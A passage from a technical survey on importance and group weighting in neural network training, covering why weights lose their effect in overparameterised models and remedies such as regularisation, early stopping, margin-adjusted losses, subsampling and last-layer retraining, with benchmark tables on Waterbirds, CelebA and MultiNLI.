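Doubling that weight raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 31.4% to 32.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the MMLU gain could be chance, but the GSM8K gain is large. The loss ignored some tokens, such as the text of the mathematics questions, so mathematics supplied only 9.9% of the tokens included in the loss. Doubling the weight raised its effective share to 18.1%. Larger weights improved mathematics further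 but eventually lowered the knowledge score, as expected if the weights still affect a trade-off between the two.

The effect did not fade in longer runs either. Li and colleagues also developed a rule that makes each source's weight inversely proportional to the square root of its recent average loss. In training on web text, mathematics and code, the rule raised the average score on five benchmarks by 5.9 points in a run of 120 billion tokens and by 7.8 points in a run of 240 billion. The longer run drew 15 billion tokens of mathematics from a collection of 17.2 billion, and smaller fractions of the other two collections, so it had no need to repeat any text, which makes it quite different from training with more passes over the same examples.

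Part of the gain may come from faster training. In a simplified model that Li and colleagues analyse, one setting of the parameters fits both sources perfectly, so there is no lasting trade-off between their losses. The weights still affect how low each loss is after a fixed number of steps, because a larger weight acts as a larger step size for its source.

### Errors that the model cannot memorise

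A model may also be unable to fit its training data however long it trains, for instance when two patients have identical scans but different diagnoses. The weights then still determine how the model compromises between the conflicting examples. Noisy labels preserve the effect of weights only if the model can't memorise them, and Byrd and Lipton's network did memorise them.

Xu and colleagues describe a linear classifier trained on data that is only partly separable. The separable part pushes the parameters towards a maximum-margin direction that doesn't depend on the weights. On the rest, the weighted loss has a single finite minimum, and changing the weights moves that minimum. On Vo and Truong's half-moons, with equal numbers of examples in each class, a linear classifier could not separate the two shapes, and after 10,000 epochs its boundary still favoured the class with the larger weight.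 The small network did separate them, and its final share of positive predictions did not depend on the weights.

When people retrain only the last layer of a large network, there can be far fewer parameters to train than examples. The model then usually can't fit every example, so the choice of weights still matters. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weights in this setting. Holstege and colleagues also retrained only the last layer, which may be why they gained from tuning the weights.

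### Limited training time and learned features

Training may stop long before the weights lose their effect, even in a model that could fit every training example. Soudry and colleagues prove that after t training steps the training loss has fallen roughly in proportion to 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction only in proportion to 1/ln t. The loss can therefore be tiny while the boundary is still far from its limit. Byrd and Lipton point out that Lipton and colleagues tested their label-shift weights on networks trained for 10 epochs, although test accuracy can take up to 200 epochs to settle. Some of the benefit in such tests may depend on when training stopped.

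Zhao and Thrampoulidis tracked the early training of a small network that classified four handwritten digits. Two digits had 100 training images each and the other two had 10 each. Without importance weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but it began to tell the rare ones apart only at about step 183. With importance weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

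The last gap in the theory concerns networks that learn features, meaning their internal representation of the data changes substantially during training. The theorem of Zhai and colleagues covers networks so wide that their features hardly change. Researchers call this the lazy regime and, according to *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), generally consider it undesirable in practice. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) cites theoretical evidence that networks can perform better when they learn features. In such networks, the weights could affect which features develop early on. The span argument assumes fixed features, so it can't rule out a lasting difference.

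The simplified model behind Zhao and Thrampoulidis's case for square-root weights changes its features during training. It ends with the same outputs on the training examples with or without weights, because it can fit every label. But it treats each training example's features as free parameters and has no inputs, so it can't make predictions about new images. For ordinary networks that learn features, the main evidence that weights lose their effect on new data is still experimental, and it comes mostly from small image classifiers trained for hundreds of epochs.

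## Ways to make group weights matter in large networks

Group weights lose their effect when a model can fit every training example and trains with one of the usual losses until it does. Changing any of these conditions can restore the effect. Penalizing the parameters or stopping training early keeps the model from fitting every example, and with some losses the weights continue to affect the model until training ends. One can also change what the model has to fit by deleting examples or retraining only its last layer.

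### Penalties on large parameters

Suppose training minimises the weighted loss plus μ/2 times the squared length of the parameter vector. Fitting an example exactly usually takes larger parameters, which now add to the objective, so the model has to compromise and the weights affect how. The earlier model with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and targets 0 and 1 shows this. Without a penalty, it ends with predictions of 0 and 1 under any positive weights. With half the squared error as the loss and weights scaled to sum to 1, a penalty gives these final predictions:

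| Penalty μ | Ratio of weights | First prediction (target 0) | Second prediction (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 to 1 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| 0.001 | 1 to 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 1 to 9 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Group weights make a difference only when the penalty is large enough that the model fits its training data noticeably worse. Zhai and colleagues prove this for very wide networks trained with squared loss. If the penalised, weighted network's final training loss is below ε, its predictions differ from those of an unpenalised, unweighted network by at most an amount proportional to √ε. In their test on six handwritten digits, ordinary training, group weighting and Group DRO still converged to the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, the three methods reached different parameters, but the training loss no longer reached zero.

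For classifiers, the penalty also stops the parameters from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton use this to explain why a penalty preserved some effect of the weights on their cat and dog networks while dropout did not. Dropout switches off random units during training, in this case half of the hidden units. People often use it for the same purpose as a penalty, but it doesn't discourage large parameters. Byrd and Lipton also object that the effect of a given weight now depends on the strength of the penalty, and that the theory of importance weighting provides no rule for choosing that strength.

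Sagawa and colleagues measured how much Group DRO depends on regularisation. These are worst-group accuracies on test data:

| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
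| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

The penalty made ERM much worse on Waterbirds. The network could no longer fit every training image, and ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% under Group DRO. A penalty therefore needs to be combined with an objective that protects the rare groups. The penalty also lowered Group DRO's average test accuracy by about one point on both image datasets. On MultiNLI, stronger penalties left worst-group accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

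Even with a strong penalty, small groups overfit more. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy under Group DRO was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a margin for overfitting to each group's loss before picking the worst group:

$$\hat R_g + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

The adjustment adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n training examples. With C = 2, the best value found on Waterbirds, it adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The same term would not affect training in ERM, because it doesn't depend on the model's parameters.

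Other parts of ordinary training regularise too. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, in *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, tuned the batch size, the random alterations applied to training images, and label smoothing, which replaces targets of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values. This tuning matched the best specialised methods for imbalanced classes without any weights. They found that the specialised methods that worked also regularised, while those that failed overfitted the rare classes. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the rare classes peaked in networks with about 20 million parameters and fell in larger ones, although larger networks kept improving on balanced data. Weights should therefore get credit only when a weighted model beats a well-tuned unweighted one.

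### Stopping while the weights still matter

Weights can change the order in which a network learns even if they don't change where it ends up. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show how in the simplified network behind their case for square-root weights. The network has to learn several distinctions between classes, each with a strength σ set by the class sizes. (The strengths are the singular values of the matrix of labels.) If half the classes are common, with R times as many examples as the rare ones, the relative strengths are

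$$\underbrace{\sqrt{R}}_{\text{common from common}} \qquad \underbrace{\sqrt{(R+1)/2}}_{\text{common from rare}} \qquad \underbrace{1}_{\text{rare from rare}}$$

When the parameters start close to zero, the network learns each distinction at a time proportional to

$$T = \frac{1}{\sigma\lambda}$$

where λ is the factor by which the weights speed it up, and equals 1 without weights. For R = 10, the strengths are 3.2, 2.3 and 1, so telling the rare classes apart takes 3.2 times as long as telling the common ones apart. With square-root weights, the slowest distinction takes only 13% longer than the fastest. That figure stays below √2 − 1, or about 41%, however large R is, whereas without weights it is √R − 1 and has no limit.

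Their experiment with four handwritten digits, described earlier, had the same ratio. The unweighted network learned the three distinctions in this order, at about steps 40, 150 and 183, while the fully weighted network made balanced progress by about step 70.

The simplified network predicts this order but not the timing, since it puts the second distinction only 35% later than the first. It also implies that full weights would make the rare digits separate first. In the experiments, the weighted network classified the rare digits correctly from the start when they were 0 and 1, but took longer when they were 2 and 3. Weights sped up learning of the rare digits in every combination that Zhao and Thrampoulidis tried.

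Stopping training at that point produces a network that has learned the rare classes while the weights still matter. The early-stopping rows in the table above show how well this can work with Group DRO. It is hard to know when to stop, because average accuracy is a poor guide. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) chose the stopping point and other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they used average validation accuracy instead, worst-group test accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Zhai and colleagues note that other researchers found no significant gain over ERM from such methods on more realistic datasets, even with early stopping.

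### A loss whose tail falls more slowly

With the logistic loss, a weight of w only subtracts ln w from u, the output in favour of the correct class, and this matters less and less as u grows. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replace the part of the loss that applies to large outputs:

$$\ell(u) = \begin{cases} \text{an ordinary decreasing loss} & \text{if } u < \beta \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{[\,u-(\beta-1)\,]^{\alpha}} & \text{if } u \ge \beta \end{cases}$$

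When the output u is large, the loss with weight w is about w/u^α, which is the unweighted loss at an output of u/w^(1/α). The weight therefore divides the output instead of subtracting from it. With α = 1, a weight of 9 divides the output by 9, which is the same proportional change at an output of 300 as at 3.

In the earlier example with one training example from A at x = −1, one from B at x = 1 and nine times the weight on B, the logistic loss eventually moved the boundary back to 0. With the new loss and α = 1, the boundary settles at about −0.35, which leaves B about twice as much room as A. For any linear model on separable data, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the direction

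$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\|\theta\|=1} \sum_i \frac{w_i}{(y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)^{\alpha}}$$

among the directions that classify every training example correctly, where y_i is 1 or −1. Unlike the maximum-margin direction, this depends on the weights.

B's extra room in the example is a factor of 2.08, the cube root of 9, so giving a class much more room takes a very large weight. The guarantee that Wang and colleagues prove for accuracy on new data reflects this. Let the common class have τ times as many examples as the rare one, and let the test data be balanced. If the rare class's weight is between τ³/2 and 2τ³, then with high probability the error rate is at most

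$$\exp\left(-\,c\,\frac{n}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\|\mu\|^4}{d}\right)$$

where n is the number of examples, d the number of features, ‖μ‖ the distance of each class's centre from the origin, and c a constant. For an imbalance of ten to one, the weight is therefore about 1,000 instead of the usual 10. Under the same assumptions, with Gaussian noise and a severe enough imbalance, the maximum-margin classifier has an error rate of at least 1/8.

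The assumptions are strong. Each input is its class's centre plus noise that is independent across features and rarely extreme, and the two centres are at right angles. The number of features must also exceed roughly the cube of the number of examples, so 1,000 examples would require more than a billion features.

Wang and colleagues also tested the loss on networks that don't meet these assumptions, training them until they fitted every example. One task was telling cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs, and the other used a 2% sample of CelebA with 33 images in its smallest group. Weighting gave significantly higher test accuracy with the new loss than with the standard one in every comparison, by up to 9 points. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 improved results further with the new loss but had little effect with the standard one. The researchers used the largest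 powers that kept training stable, which were well below the power of 3 in the theorem. Early stopping improved results with both losses, and on CelebA it removed most of the new loss's advantage.

### Different margins for different groups

Instead of relying on weights to shift the boundary, one can set the margins directly. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, give each class or group three settings in the logistic loss:

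$$\ell(u) = w\,\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,\iota\,-\,\Delta u}\right)$$

Here w is the usual importance weight, ι is added to the exponent, and Δ multiplies the output u. When outputs are large, the loss is about w·exp(ι − Δu), so w and ι only shift the output by a fixed amount, but Δ rescales it. If Δ is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, an example from B must have twice the output of one from A to reach a similarly low loss. In the two-example case, these values of Δ put the boundary at −0.33.

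Kini and colleagues prove that for a linear model on separable data with at least one example from each class, w and ι have no effect on the final direction. The model's parameter vector approaches the direction of the shortest vector that gives every common example an output of at least 1 and every rare example an output of at least Δ_common/Δ_rare. This result needs no further assumptions about the data, but their formulas for the error rate assume Gaussian clusters and a number of features that grows in proportion to the number of examples.

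A small Δ for the rare class weakens that class's gradients at the start of training. When all outputs are zero, each example's gradient is proportional to wΔ, so halving Δ has the same effect as halving the class's weight. A larger w or ι for that class can compensate until the margins grow large enough to dominate. Ordinary importance weights can therefore speed up training even where they have no effect on the final model.

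On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest, ordinary weights raised balanced accuracy only from 71.9% to 72.6%. Tuning Δ raised it to 79.6%, and tuning ι alone raised it to 80.8%, the same as tuning both. In theory, ι shouldn't matter at the end of training, but the theory covers linear models in the limit, and real training runs may stop well short of it. Kini and colleagues also tuned these settings on the test set, which probably inflates all three tuned results.

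The results on Waterbirds fit the theory better. They trained for 300 epochs, used the final network, and set Δ by a rule based on group size without tuning it:

| Loss | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| With ι | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| With Δ | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| With both | 76.7% | 78.9% |

These worst-group accuracies are still well below the 84.6% to 90.5% that Group DRO reached with a strong penalty. Changing the loss appears most useful for training to the end without strong regularisation.

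Both kinds of loss also need tuning. In the cat and dog test, Wang and colleagues searched the published range of settings for the loss with both ι and Δ and got only 58.6%. A wider search added about 10 points, which put that loss 2 points ahead of their own. On CelebA, when each loss was combined with Group DRO, Wang and colleagues' loss had a worst-group accuracy 8 points higher than Kini and colleagues' loss. A much simpler method, deleting examples from the larger groups, was highly competitive on both datasets.

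### Deleting examples from the common groups

Deleting examples from the larger groups can change the final model even where weights can't. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues explain why this helps rare groups. A large model can fit its training data by learning a general rule and memorising the exceptions, and they argue that training favours rules with few exceptions. On Waterbirds, a rule based on the background has about 240 exceptions among 4,795 images. Giving those images larger weights doesn't change the number of exceptions. But keeping only 56 images from each of the four groups leaves 224 images, and the rule is wrong for 112 of them, which is no better than guessing.

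They trained models of different sizes with equal group weights. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. This rose to over 60% in networks wide enough to fit every training image, while the average error fell. On Waterbirds, they used fixed image features and varied the number of parameters. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 parameters, and models large enough to fit every training image had errors of at least 42.4%. In simulations, larger models did worse on the rare groups only when the common groups were much bigger and the misleading feature was easier to learn than the true one. With balanced groups, the larger models did better.

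A large model trained on a subsample of less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that a low worst-group error may require giving up either the large model or the full dataset.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, a 2022 paper, proves that balancing can also help a maximum-margin classifier when the features have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common. The margin depends on the examples closest to the boundary, and a larger group usually contains more extreme ones.

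Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest leaves only 4.7% of Waterbirds, 3.4% of CelebA and 4.4% of MultiNLI. It also loses more precision than weighting does. In the running example, subsampling leaves 200 examples, while weighting gives an effective sample size of 360. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 224 examples, while weighting gives an effective size of about 650. Subsampling is therefore a poor choice for a small model that already responds to weights.

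Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods with more equal tuning than most papers, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset and running each combination five times. They applied the weights by resampling. These are the worst-group accuracies, with the best stopping point for each method:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Minutes per epoch |
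|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 39 |
| Equal group weights | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 33 |
| Subsampled groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 39 |

Subsampling did about as well as weighting and took less than a sixth of the time. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. The ERM results are far higher than the 60.0% and 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for Waterbirds and CelebA in 2019. Careful tuning and choosing when to stop training therefore accounted for much of the improvement that other papers credit to special methods.

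Weighting performed about as well as subsampling here because Idrissi and colleagues stopped training at the right time. In an artificial example with 1,200 noise features, both methods learned the true feature, but the weighted model's worst-group accuracy then fell as training continued. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it is less sensitive to the length of training.

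### Retraining the last layer

Subsampling the whole training set also discards images that could teach the network what birds look like. Deep feature reweighting, the method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022), avoids this by balancing only the data used to refit the last layer. It first trains a network on all the data in the ordinary way, then freezes every layer except the last and refits that layer on a small set of examples in which the background doesn't predict the bird. The idea is that ordinary training already learns features of both the bird and the background, and its only fault is giving the background too much influence on the final answer. Even for large networks, refitting the last layer takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

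*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the second step as a logistic regression on the frozen features. Group weights matter in this regression when it can't fit every example. The 50-layer networks common in these tests produce 2,048 features per image, so the last layer usually can't fit every image in a balanced set of 5,548 from CelebA. It can fit a balanced set of 224 Waterbirds images, so group weights matter there only if a regularization penalty forces a trade-off between the groups.

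In 2026, Jo and colleagues compared two versions of last-layer retraining with other methods. One version uses group labels on the training data. The other, called AFR, needs them only on the validation data and gives more weight to examples with high losses. CMNIST consists of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading clue to the label. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | CMNIST |
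|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% | 3.4% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 90.2% | 80.7% | 58.0% | 59.8% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 68.7% | 53.5% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 89.3% | 69.0% | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer matched Group DRO's worst-group accuracy and had a higher average accuracy (97.0% versus 92.7%). Retraining did less well on the other datasets, and on CivilComments deep feature reweighting was no better than ERM. Wrong labels harm AFR as much as they harm Group DRO. With 30% of the Waterbirds training labels flipped, AFR's worst-group accuracy fell to 52.9%.

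Last-layer retraining can only use information that reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes in earlier layers, which may be part of the problem on CMNIST. They retrain the classifier on features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.
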